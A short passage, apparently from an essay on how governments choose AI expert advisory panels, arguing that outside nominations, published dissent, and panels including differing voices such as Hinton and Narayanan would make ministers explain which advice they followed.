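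Outside nominations and published dissent would make this harder, as they would for the advisers to a single national project. Governments could also publish the question a panel will be asked before it starts work. A panel with both Hinton and Narayanan on it would probably agree on less, but the minister would have to explain why he followed one and not the other.
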